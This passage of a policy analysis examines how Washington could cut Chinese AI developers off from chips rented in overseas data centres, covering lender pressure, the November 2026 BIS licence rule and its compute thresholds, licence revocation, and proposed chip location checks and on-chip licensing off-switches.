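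The two banks may not be able to demand early repayment alone. When many lenders share a loan, a majority, often two-thirds by value, normally has to approve such a demand. Citigroup and JPMorgan each committed about $120 million to an earlier $2.8 billion loan to Bridge, together less than 9% of the total. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg in mid-November that their own firms had not changed their terms.

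Some lenders also collect information that a government would want. Macquarie lent Nscale $105 million towards the Norwegian project on condition that Nscale monitor how ByteDance's unit used the chips and report any suspicious configurations. This monitoring could reveal evidence of a forbidden training run without an inspector visiting the site.

Insurers could have a similar effect, although there is no well-known case of one forcing out a Chinese AI tenant. Commercial policies often exclude payments that would expose the insurer to sanctions, and lenders generally require borrowers to keep their buildings and equipment insured. If an insurer withdrew cover because of a tenant, the operator could default on its loan even if the lender had no objection to the tenant.

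Pressure from lenders is hard to reverse after a crisis. Faisal reports that S&P, the credit-rating agency, expected lenders and operators to remain cautious even if Washington withdrew the November rule the next day. Washington could lift an order as soon as a treaty dispute ended, but it could not make a bank in Singapore resume lending.

### An operator outside US jurisdiction

A Malaysian or Japanese operator would often break no local law by ignoring a request from the US government. Complying could even put the operator in breach of contract. English courts, for example, generally do not excuse a company from performing a contract because a foreign country's law forbids it, unless the contract has to be performed in that country. An operator in Malaysia with a contract under English law would therefore want a clause expressly allowing it to stop service to comply with US export rules.

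The tenant could then claim the extra cost of renting elsewhere. If 2,000 accelerators had four years left on their lease at $3 an hour each and the market price had risen to $4, the claim would be about $70 million. The operator would also have to replace the lost rent. Purush points out that the operator could still owe money for reserved power, construction work and loan interest.

An operator that refused to terminate a contract would put its future supply of servers at risk. In late November Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it and its partners worked out how to comply with the new rules, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). A halt that covers whole countries presumably also hurts operators with no Chinese tenants, and they may press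 their governments to make the operators that refuse cooperate.

An operator's choice would depend heavily on how much it still had to build. DayOne spent $3.1 billion on land, buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, about six times its revenue, so alarming its lenders would be very risky. A company that had finished building, repaid its loans and filled its halls with long-term tenants could hold out for much longer. Washington might do better to offer such a company a replacement tenant. Nvidia already promises to rent computing power from some of its customers to help them borrow, and a similar promise could cover the rent an operator would lose by expelling a Chinese developer.

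## Revoking and withholding chip licences

A data centre operator with empty halls needs more accelerators, and it often needs a US licence to get them. BIS, which grants these licences, can keep new chips from a Malaysian company if a Chinese developer is going to use them, but it cannot order the company to close a tenant's account. It has had a rule for blocking such chips since 19 November 2026.

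Withholding a licence can stop a tenancy from starting, but it is much less useful against a training run already under way, because the operator has the chips and can keep running them while it waits for a decision.

### How a chip licence reaches a tenant

An export licence permits a particular export, reexport or in-country transfer. The supplier tells BIS what it wants to send, to whom and for what purpose, and BIS approves the application, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. BIS said in its 2009 opinion that selling computing time is not one of these transactions. To influence who rents a chip, BIS therefore has to regulate how the chip gets to the data centre.

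In November 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever they operated. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider with servers abroad. But a Singaporean company could still buy the chips and rent them to Alibaba.

Another rule then made it unclear whether even this requirement still applied. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for trusted buyers. It also included a new control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Most countries would each have had an allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance, the measure of chip power in US export rules) through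 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule would therefore have worked rather like a compute cap imposed by one government on others.

Industry and several US allies protested the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. But the rule had also incorporated the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips, and exporters were unsure whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) traces the confusion to the May 2025 announcement.

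The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to clarify whether the 2023 licence requirement still applied. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026, confirmed that it did, in "all destinations outside the United States". During that year, some exporters may have made sales that they thought were lawful but BIS considered unlawful. The November 2026 rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and dealt with the Singaporean company that rents its chips to Alibaba.

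### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new control on data centres is section 744.24 of the EAR. A supplier needs a licence when all of the following are true:

- The item is an advanced AI chip, or a server or other product that contains one. Related software and technology also count.
- The supplier is exporting, reexporting or transferring it.
- The supplier knows that a data centre will use it to provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly.
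- The computing power is for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

"Knowledge" again includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from evidence that a company deliberately avoided finding out. In the earlier example, the Singaporean chip owner could not safely ignore a reseller whose invoices all went to Shanghai. If the reseller dealt with a convincing Japanese intermediary, the chip owner might not know, and its purchase would then not need a licence under this section. The words "directly or indirectly" cover tenancies through intermediaries, but only if the supplier knows about them.

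The control still applies after delivery. Suppose the chip owner buys 2,000 accelerators for a Japanese bank, the bank leaves after a year, and the Shanghai developer wants to use them. Under the rule, the owner or operator must get a licence before giving the developer access. A data centre that follows the rules may therefore have to check whether it needs a licence every time a tenant changes.

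Two published descriptions of the rule would mislead an operator. The regulated event is still the supply or transfer of the chip, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the rule treats remote access as an export. The rule covers tenants whose parent company is in an arms-embargoed country, even if the data centre is elsewhere, such as in Norway. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) instead describes restrictions on data centres located in those countries.

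### Converting the threshold into chips

A volume of computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12 million TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Manufacturers often advertise a rate that assumes many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. The EAR use the lower, "dense" rate, which for the H100 is half the advertised one.

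For an H100, the calculation is:

*1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP*

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 chips exceed the threshold*

The same method gives these figures for other Nvidia chips:

| Chip | Peak dense rate (trillions per second) | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 8 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
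| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

The last two are Blackwell chips. Five racks of 72 B200-class chips would exceed the threshold, and INF Tech reportedly used 32 racks in Indonesia. Its 2,304 chips, at 36,000 TPP each, total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. Tencent's planned 6,000 GB300s would reach 30 times the threshold.

TPP is an imperfect measure of how fast a chip can train models. The GB300's TPP is high because of its four-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for running finished models, so 201 GB300s would train a model more slowly than 758 H100s.

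A tenancy just below the threshold could still do a substantial amount of training. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits, a common precision for training, gives 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40% of that rate, the chips would do about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and would take nearly 13 months to reach 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. One such tenancy would therefore pose little threat to a treaty with a cap near that level, but ten working together could reach 10^25 operations in about 39 days.

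BIS anticipated this by adding up the chips in "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A developer with 700 H100s in each of ten buildings could run ten separate experiments. If the operator connected the buildings so that all 7,000 chips could work on one model, they would count as one data centre, at more than nine times the threshold.

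The rule is hard to apply to a developer that rents from ten operators and connects the clusters itself. Some training methods let distant clusters work separately for hours and exchange only occasional updates over an ordinary internet connection. These methods are somewhat less efficient, but each operator would see only one small tenant, so none would have the knowledge the rule requires.

Operators with several Chinese tenants would also want to know whether to count them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to compute for "companies" in the rule's summary but for "an entity" in its background section. Ten tenants with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold if counted together but fall far below it if counted separately. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how to aggregate compute as key subjects for companies to raise with BIS. It also suggests that operators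 with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

### Five countries and the exceptions

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to forbidden buyers. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS has not published its evidence for each country. There is probably a reason for listing each one, since most of the known Chinese rentals are in Southeast Asia, but without the evidence a government cannot tell what it would need to do to get off the list.

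The provision for adding countries to the list may matter most in a treaty crisis. The commerce secretary can add a country after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Japan is not on the list, although Tencent reportedly rents many Blackwell chips in Osaka. If Japan refused to help with a cut-off, the United States could add it and require a licence for every advanced chip sold to foreign-owned data centres there. That would punish an ally's whole AI industry over one tenant, so it is more plausible as a threat than as a measure the United States would carry out.

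Companies with US headquarters do not need the country licence if the shipments are reported, which must happen monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore keep equipping its own data centre in Malaysia. It would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it knew that the new chips would give a Chinese developer access above the threshold.

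The data-centre control also has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show users. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception spares ByteDance and Alibaba much of the disruption to their consumer businesses, but it is hard to check without monitoring the workload, because the same accelerators can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. It also means BIS has no licence to withhold. If ByteDance moved an exempt cluster to a forbidden training run, the US government would first have to show that the use had changed.

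Shipments already on their way on 19 November have a short reprieve and can, on certain conditions, be completed by 21 December.

### Chips inside the United States

The rule almost certainly does not cover a Chinese company that rents accelerators in Virginia, because the licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A sale from Nvidia to an operator in Virginia is not an export. Bringing a finished chip from Taiwan to Virginia is an import, and the EAR define in-country transfers as taking place within a foreign country. BIS refers to "overseas data centers" in one place and to data centres "wherever located" in another. The second phrase could be read to include US facilities, but given the limits of the licence requirement, it seems to mean that no foreign country is exempt, including close allies.

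Closing this gap would take an act of Congress, such as the Remote Access Security Act, or an emergency sanction. Chinese developers have the most legal freedom to rent compute in the United States, but Washington could also cut them off fastest there, because an American operator has to obey an emergency order on the day it is issued. The developers probably understand this, and it gives them one more reason to stay offshore.

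### What happens to an operator that carries on

Data centres that already had Chinese tenants above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, and applying by then may not be enough. US agencies normally have 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and that period is paused while the applicant supplies missing information. Even an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting for a decision at the deadline.

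An operator that has no licence by then and keeps serving its tenant may "face future export restrictions". BIS does not specify the restrictions there, but elsewhere in the rule it mentions putting foreign companies on the Entity List or temporarily prohibiting exports to them. Either would mainly stop the operator from getting more American chips.

A temporary denial order, one way of prohibiting exports, can also forbid other companies to service equipment the operator already has. This would reduce the operator's computing capacity, but slowly. Meta reported about 220 unexpected interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024. If every fault had permanently destroyed a chip, which is unlikely, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate. An operator without spare parts could therefore finish a three-month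 training run with nearly all its chips still working.

BIS has stronger penalties for new tenancies. An operator that gives a Chinese developer access above the threshold after 19 November without a licence violates the EAR. The civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction, and deliberate violations can lead to prison sentences. A foreign company with no property in the United States might not pay, though its executives would have to be careful about where they travelled.

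Threatening to restrict an operator's chip licences is a weaker way to end existing tenancies than ordering the operator to stop. The threat has little effect on a company that has finished building. Washington would also impose the restrictions only after the operator had kept the tenant past the deadline, and the training run might be complete by then. An order would give the operator a better defence if the tenant sued for breach of contract, because the fact that it might be unable to buy chips next year is a poor legal excuse for ending a lease.

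Carrying out the threat would also end the leverage it gives Washington. An operator that could no longer buy American chips would have little reason to expel its Chinese tenant, which might by then be its best remaining customer. Washington would do better to leave the operator some hope of receiving its next shipment.

### Suspending and revoking a licence already granted

Operators that do get a licence will depend on BIS's continued approval, because section 750.8 of the EAR lets BIS revise, suspend or revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice. BIS can stop a shipment at any stage and, if it is already at sea, order the carrier to unload it or send it back. It can do so because of a change in foreign policy, without first proving a violation.

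Courts offer less protection here than they gave TikTok in 2020. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most BIS decisions from the law that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. CyberScoop notes that the department relied on the same act to issue the 132-page November rule without first inviting comments. A company could still claim that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would probably lose its shipments while the case was pending.

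BIS has used these powers against China at short notice. In May 2024 it revoked some of the licences that allowed Intel and Qualcomm to supply Huawei, weeks after Huawei had launched a laptop with a new Intel processor. The revocation stopped future deliveries but did not disable laptops already sold. At the end of May 2025 BIS told the three main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, then lifted the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal. The second case is the better model for a treaty crisis because the restriction took effect within days and ended when the two governments reached an agreement.

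Installed accelerators are more like Huawei's laptops. What revocation would do to them depends on how they got there:

| Situation of the chips | Effect of revocation or refusal |
|---|---|
| Ordered under a licence but not delivered | The delivery becomes illegal, and BIS can turn the shipment back |
| Installed before the rule, with a licence to keep serving a Chinese tenant | The operator loses permission to continue, and risks future restrictions if it does |
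| Installed under a licence whose conditions limit who may use them | Existing use may continue unless the conditions provide otherwise |
| Installed before the rule, with no licence | BIS has nothing to revoke |

A licence authorises a delivery, and revoking it does not make an earlier delivery unlawful. The operator still owns the chips, and the EAR contain no general duty to turn off a machine because the permission to ship it has ended. The licence may also belong to Nvidia or a server company, in which case BIS would notify the supplier and the operator would hear of the revocation second-hand.

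### Writing a stop order into the licence

BIS could solve much of this problem in advance by attaching conditions to chip licences. A licence might require the operator to stop serving a named tenant within 24 hours of a notice from BIS, freeze the tenant's checkpoints, and log who had administrator access. An operator that accepted these terms and then ignored a notice would be breaking the law, so the notice would work almost like a direct order to suspend the account.

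Defying a notice would also create legal risk for other companies. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone to use, sell, store, finance or service an item if they know that someone has violated the rules in connection with it. If the operator's bank and maintenance contractor knew it had defied a notice, they could break the rules themselves by financing or servicing its chips. This risk would not depend on whether the 2009 opinion still protected cloud services.

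Licence conditions are useful only to the extent that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check compliance. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on H200 sales, already relies on applicants to identify certain remote users. The Institute for Security and Technology judged the H200 requirements difficult to audit and enforce. BIS could check a condition on accounts in a Malaysian data centre more easily than one on chips in Shanghai, because its officers might be allowed into the Malaysian building. BIS would still need the Malaysian government's permission to visit and someone who could read the operator's logs.

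A clause letting BIS cut off any licensed tenant on a day's notice might also deter Chinese developers from renting under the licence at all, because they would expect to lose access to the chips whenever relations deteriorated. Tying the clause to a finding under the treaty could make it more tolerable, but Washington would then have to wait for the finding.

### The argument over chips already in use

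The legal status of tenancies that began before November 2026 is in dispute. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access.

Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips that are "for" an entity headquartered in China. Indosat, an Indonesian company, reportedly bought its Blackwells only after it had found a customer in Shanghai, INF Tech. BIS could argue that the chips were therefore for INF Tech from the beginning, even though Indosat bought and kept them. If that were right, the original sale would have needed a licence, and General Prohibition Ten could make it illegal to keep using the chips. This would give Washington something close to an order to stop using them, without any new law.

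There is good evidence against such a broad reading. The example BIS gave in 2023 involved a Chinese cloud provider. Lawyers considered the INF Tech arrangement legal, and BIS's enforcement office was still treating remote use as lawful in August 2026. BIS also calls section 744.24 a "new control" and a "logical extension" of the existing ones. If the old rules already covered the same rentals, that description would be odd, and Congress would have had less reason to work on the Remote Access Security Act.

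The May 2026 guidance contains a related, implicit threat. BIS told bona fide data-centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to cease the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of advanced chips. This list closely matches the activities in General Prohibition Ten, so BIS apparently had that provision in mind. In a crisis, it could publish the further notice in an afternoon. The notice would have most force against chips that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary had bought without a licence. An operator that had bought its chips lawfully and rented them to a Chinese company could reply that there had been no violation, and BIS would again have to argue about the word "for".

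### Who wrote the rule and who will enforce it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but when it announced this one, it said the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

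The announcement followed a public quarrel over Megaspeed. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late in restricting the company's supply of Nvidia chips. Trump said he understood both sides and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. House Democrats have since asked for records to establish whether officials mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

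The rule has legal force because BIS issued it, but its origin in other departments could affect how well it works. BIS officials will have to interpret terms they did not choose, so an operator with a question about linked data centres may wait longer for a reliable answer. However, the Treasury has far more experience than BIS of making foreign companies comply with American restrictions, and its involvement suggests that Washington could combine a licence decision with sanctions.

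Megaspeed is also the best available test of how quickly BIS can act. The Commerce and Justice departments gave this account, which ABC News reports:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 its agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead the company. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month.
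- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List in late November 2026, about 17 months after the inspections. If Trump's explanation is right, part of the delay was a political choice, so it does not measure how fast BIS could work in an emergency. The delay also suggests that an administration may hesitate to use its export powers while it is trying to protect a relationship with Beijing, and it would have much more to protect under a treaty.

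Routine enforcement may be harder than a single large case. Under the rule, renting out a few hundred chips can be a violation, and a few hundred Blackwells fit in a handful of racks. BIS has few officers abroad. As recently as 2023, it reportedly had one for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. It will therefore rely heavily on operators to investigate their own customers and on suppliers to refuse doubtful orders.

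### How industry has responded

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS formal comments, so their fullest objections are still to come. Nvidia has reportedly already halted server shipments to four of the five listed countries, and lenders have begun to review loans to operators with Chinese tenants. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That total includes both contracts that customers abandoned and those waiting for a licence, and many of the delayed deals could still go ahead.

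Suppliers and banks have thus achieved much of the rule's intended effect before BIS has had to penalise anyone under it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to review their customer checks and contracts and to consider raising concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations.

Operators have some reason to hope that objections will succeed, since BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule after similar protests. An operator may therefore apply for a licence, keep its Chinese tenant while the application is pending, and see whether Washington still wants the cutoff in February.

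## Disabling chips remotely when the operator will not act

An operator can cut off a tenant by closing its account or turning off the machines. Being able to disable the chips remotely helps only if the operator refuses to do this or no longer can. A Malaysian company might refuse because its government has told it to honour the lease. It might also lose control of the chips, for instance if someone moved the servers to another country.

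A remote shutdown would have to work without help from whoever holds the chips. Nobody has publicly shown that they can do this to an Nvidia accelerator, and Nvidia denies that its chips have such a feature. Researchers have proposed several designs for a shutdown feature. Congress is close to requiring a weaker feature that would reveal a chip's location.

### Tools that exist in 2026

Whoever has the password to a server's management computer, usually the company that owns or runs the server, can turn the server off remotely. This can help when only one company in the chain refuses to act. If the reseller in the earlier example refused to cut off its Shanghai customer, the Singaporean firm that owns the machines might still have the passwords and be able to turn the machines off. If the owner refused too, Washington would have to break into the management computers, which would be a cyberattack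 on a company in a friendly country.

Some software also stops working properly when its licence runs out. Nvidia's program for dividing one chip among several virtual machines has to renew its licence from a server, and it slows down if it can't. But a developer training a large model doesn't need this program, because it uses whole chips and can rely on free software. Intel has built licensing into the processor itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites Intel's On Demand scheme, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Intel uses the scheme to sell upgrades, so it is a precedent for the technique more than for using it against an unwilling customer.

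Nvidia could withhold new drivers (the programs an operating system uses to control the chip) and new firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip itself). The versions already installed would keep working. Over a year or two, the operator would miss security fixes and support for new AI software, but a three-month training run could finish without them. Nvidia also offers many of its drivers as free downloads, so a third party could pass them on to the operator.

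The newest tool is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes it as a way for customers to monitor chips across their data centres. It was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it so that they can verify their chips' identity and location when BIS audits them. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to an operator that declines.

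Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Fleet Intelligence maps a customer's chips, monitors their health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. Nvidia has described the data as read-only, so the tool cannot turn a chip off. An operator defying Washington could also stop running it, although the missing reports would probably attract attention.

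### How location checks work

Fleet Intelligence judges a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In a check of this kind, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, which limits how far away the chip can be:

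*maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2*

A chip that replies to a server within one millisecond is within 100 kilometres of that server. A server in Singapore could not get a reply that fast from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. Delaying the reply would only make the chip look farther away.

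Real networks take indirect routes and add delays. Voltgrid News reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such location checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre state, is across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a check there might not show which country the chip was in.

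The server must also verify that the right chip is responding. Among Nvidia's chips, only the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations can prove their identity through *attestation*, a cryptographically signed report. A well-resourced adversary might still fake a chip's location.

For rented compute, the bigger problem is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia would pass every check, because they are where Indosat is supposed to keep them. Location data would help more when an operator had lost its chips or was hiding them. For example, it could have quickly narrowed down the location of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors at first failed to find at Megaspeed, if those chips had been online and new enough.

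### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as periodic location checks with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

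By November 2026 the draft allowed three kinds of tracking: inspections of buildings, statements from companies, and location signals from the chips. The third is the most demanding because each chip would have to report its location when it came online. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

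The bill, which would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, is now close to passing. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the text of this one had not yet been published on 4 December. Another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.

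None of the three kinds of tracking would stop a chip from running, but the location signals could make an off-switch easier to add later. A chip that has to identify itself to a server already has part of the mechanism a licence check needs.

### Chips that need permission to run

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. The reason is that a switch triggered by a signal would be easy to defeat, because whoever held the chip could disconnect it from the network.

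CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) had already proposed a similar scheme, in which a security module on each data-centre AI chip would block the chip from operating unless it had valid firmware and, where required, an up-to-date operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. This licence is a short digital message that the chip reads, and is unrelated to the export licences that BIS grants. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, divide a licensing system into the licence, a meter for how much work the chip has done, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when its allowance runs out.

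In Petrie's version, the process has four steps:

1. *Request.* When the chip is switched on, its allowance is zero. It generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. *Signature.* If the issuer approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed message is a licence that works only for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one.
3. *Counter.* The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance and then subtracts one for each operation it performs.
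4. *Expiry.* When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops working until it receives another licence.

The issuer would stop a training run by no longer signing licences, but the chips could keep working until they had used up the allowance in their last licence. INF Tech's roughly 2,300 chips could do about 1.6 × 10^23 operations a day at 40% of their peak rate. If they had received a week's allowance just before the crisis, they could do another 1.1 × 10^24 operations, about 8% of a 90-day run. A day's allowance would let them do about 1%.

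A single security module would be an obvious target for anyone with physical access to the chip. Petrie would instead scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential function, such as addition, and checking its own licences. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

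An alternative design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or *FlexHEG*, puts the checks in one extra processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this easier to protect physically but warns that it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip down. A cheaper option would reuse the performance counters that Nvidia builds into the H100, but Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

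These designs are a long way from use. Ansari considers on-chip metering technically plausible but says no working prototype exists. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that is secure enough, and Ansari cites a further four years for such chips to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

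A weaker version could arrive sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) argues that a firmware update could add licence checks to existing chips within about a year. The chip would need to verify that firmware is genuine, refuse to return to an older version and store data securely. Public documents suggest that the H100 can do all three. The update would not protect against physical attacks on the hardware. An operator already defying Washington would also refuse to install it, so Washington would have to make installation a condition of supply while the operator still wanted chips.

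### The H20 dispute and lost sales

A government can become wary of a chip merely because it suspects the chip can be disabled remotely. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened accelerator, for the Chinese market. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow sales again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said that US experts had described Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

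In a blog post on 5 August, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, denied that the company's chips have kill switches or back doors. He wrote that they should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. He distinguished such features from optional software that the customer controls, like the remote-wipe function on a phone. Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional, customer-controlled software for foreign neoclouds, but it still cannot disable a chip, so requiring it does not contradict Reber's denial.

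Outsiders cannot fully check Nvidia's denial that its chips contain a hidden kill switch, because the company keeps its chip designs and much of its firmware secret. But a hidden switch would be a huge commercial risk, and using it once would probably expose it. Despite the denial, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip.

An openly announced switch would presumably reduce sales in other countries too. A data centre in Jakarta would have a reason to consider Huawei's chips if the US government could disable its American ones whenever it objected to a customer. CNAS suggested that the government compensate chip designers by promising them better access to export markets if they built in the security features. Some customers might also accept more control in return for chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American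 company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped get approval. But Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring tool, and it would be much harder to persuade customers to accept an off-switch.

Buyers might trust a switch more if no single government controlled it. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes fully open-source, auditable mechanisms under multilateral control. These would partly meet Beijing's objection, but Washington would lose the ability to act alone, which is much of a switch's value to it in a crisis.

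### ASML's machines in Taiwan

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML, a Dutch company, had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines it has sold to TSMC in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML is the only maker of these machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

Accelerators would be harder to control this way than ASML's lithography machines. Only a few hundred of those machines exist, they cost around $200 million each, and ASML's engineers service them regularly. Nvidia has sold millions of accelerators and may have no contact with one after delivery. A lithography machine would also soon become unreliable without ASML's parts and updates, while most accelerators would run for years. A third bill in the defence package, the MATCH Act, would exploit this dependence on servicing. Companies such as ASML would need US permission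 to service restricted machines in China, Faisal reports.

TSMC has little reason to interfere with the switch, because it would presumably rather lose its machines than let an invading army use them. A Malaysian operator that wanted to keep its Chinese tenant would have a strong reason to interfere. It could also buy its next chips elsewhere, whereas TSMC has no other supplier for its machines.

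### Keys, outages and other tenants

Whoever holds the signing key decides which chips run. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences, making the off-switch useless. The thief could not use the key to shut chips down, because a licence can only add to the allowance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue the licences, also treats forgery as a major risk. Petrie recommends keeping keys in specially secured hardware, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to sign. Petrie also recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, because destroying every copy of a key would permanently disable the chips that depend on it.

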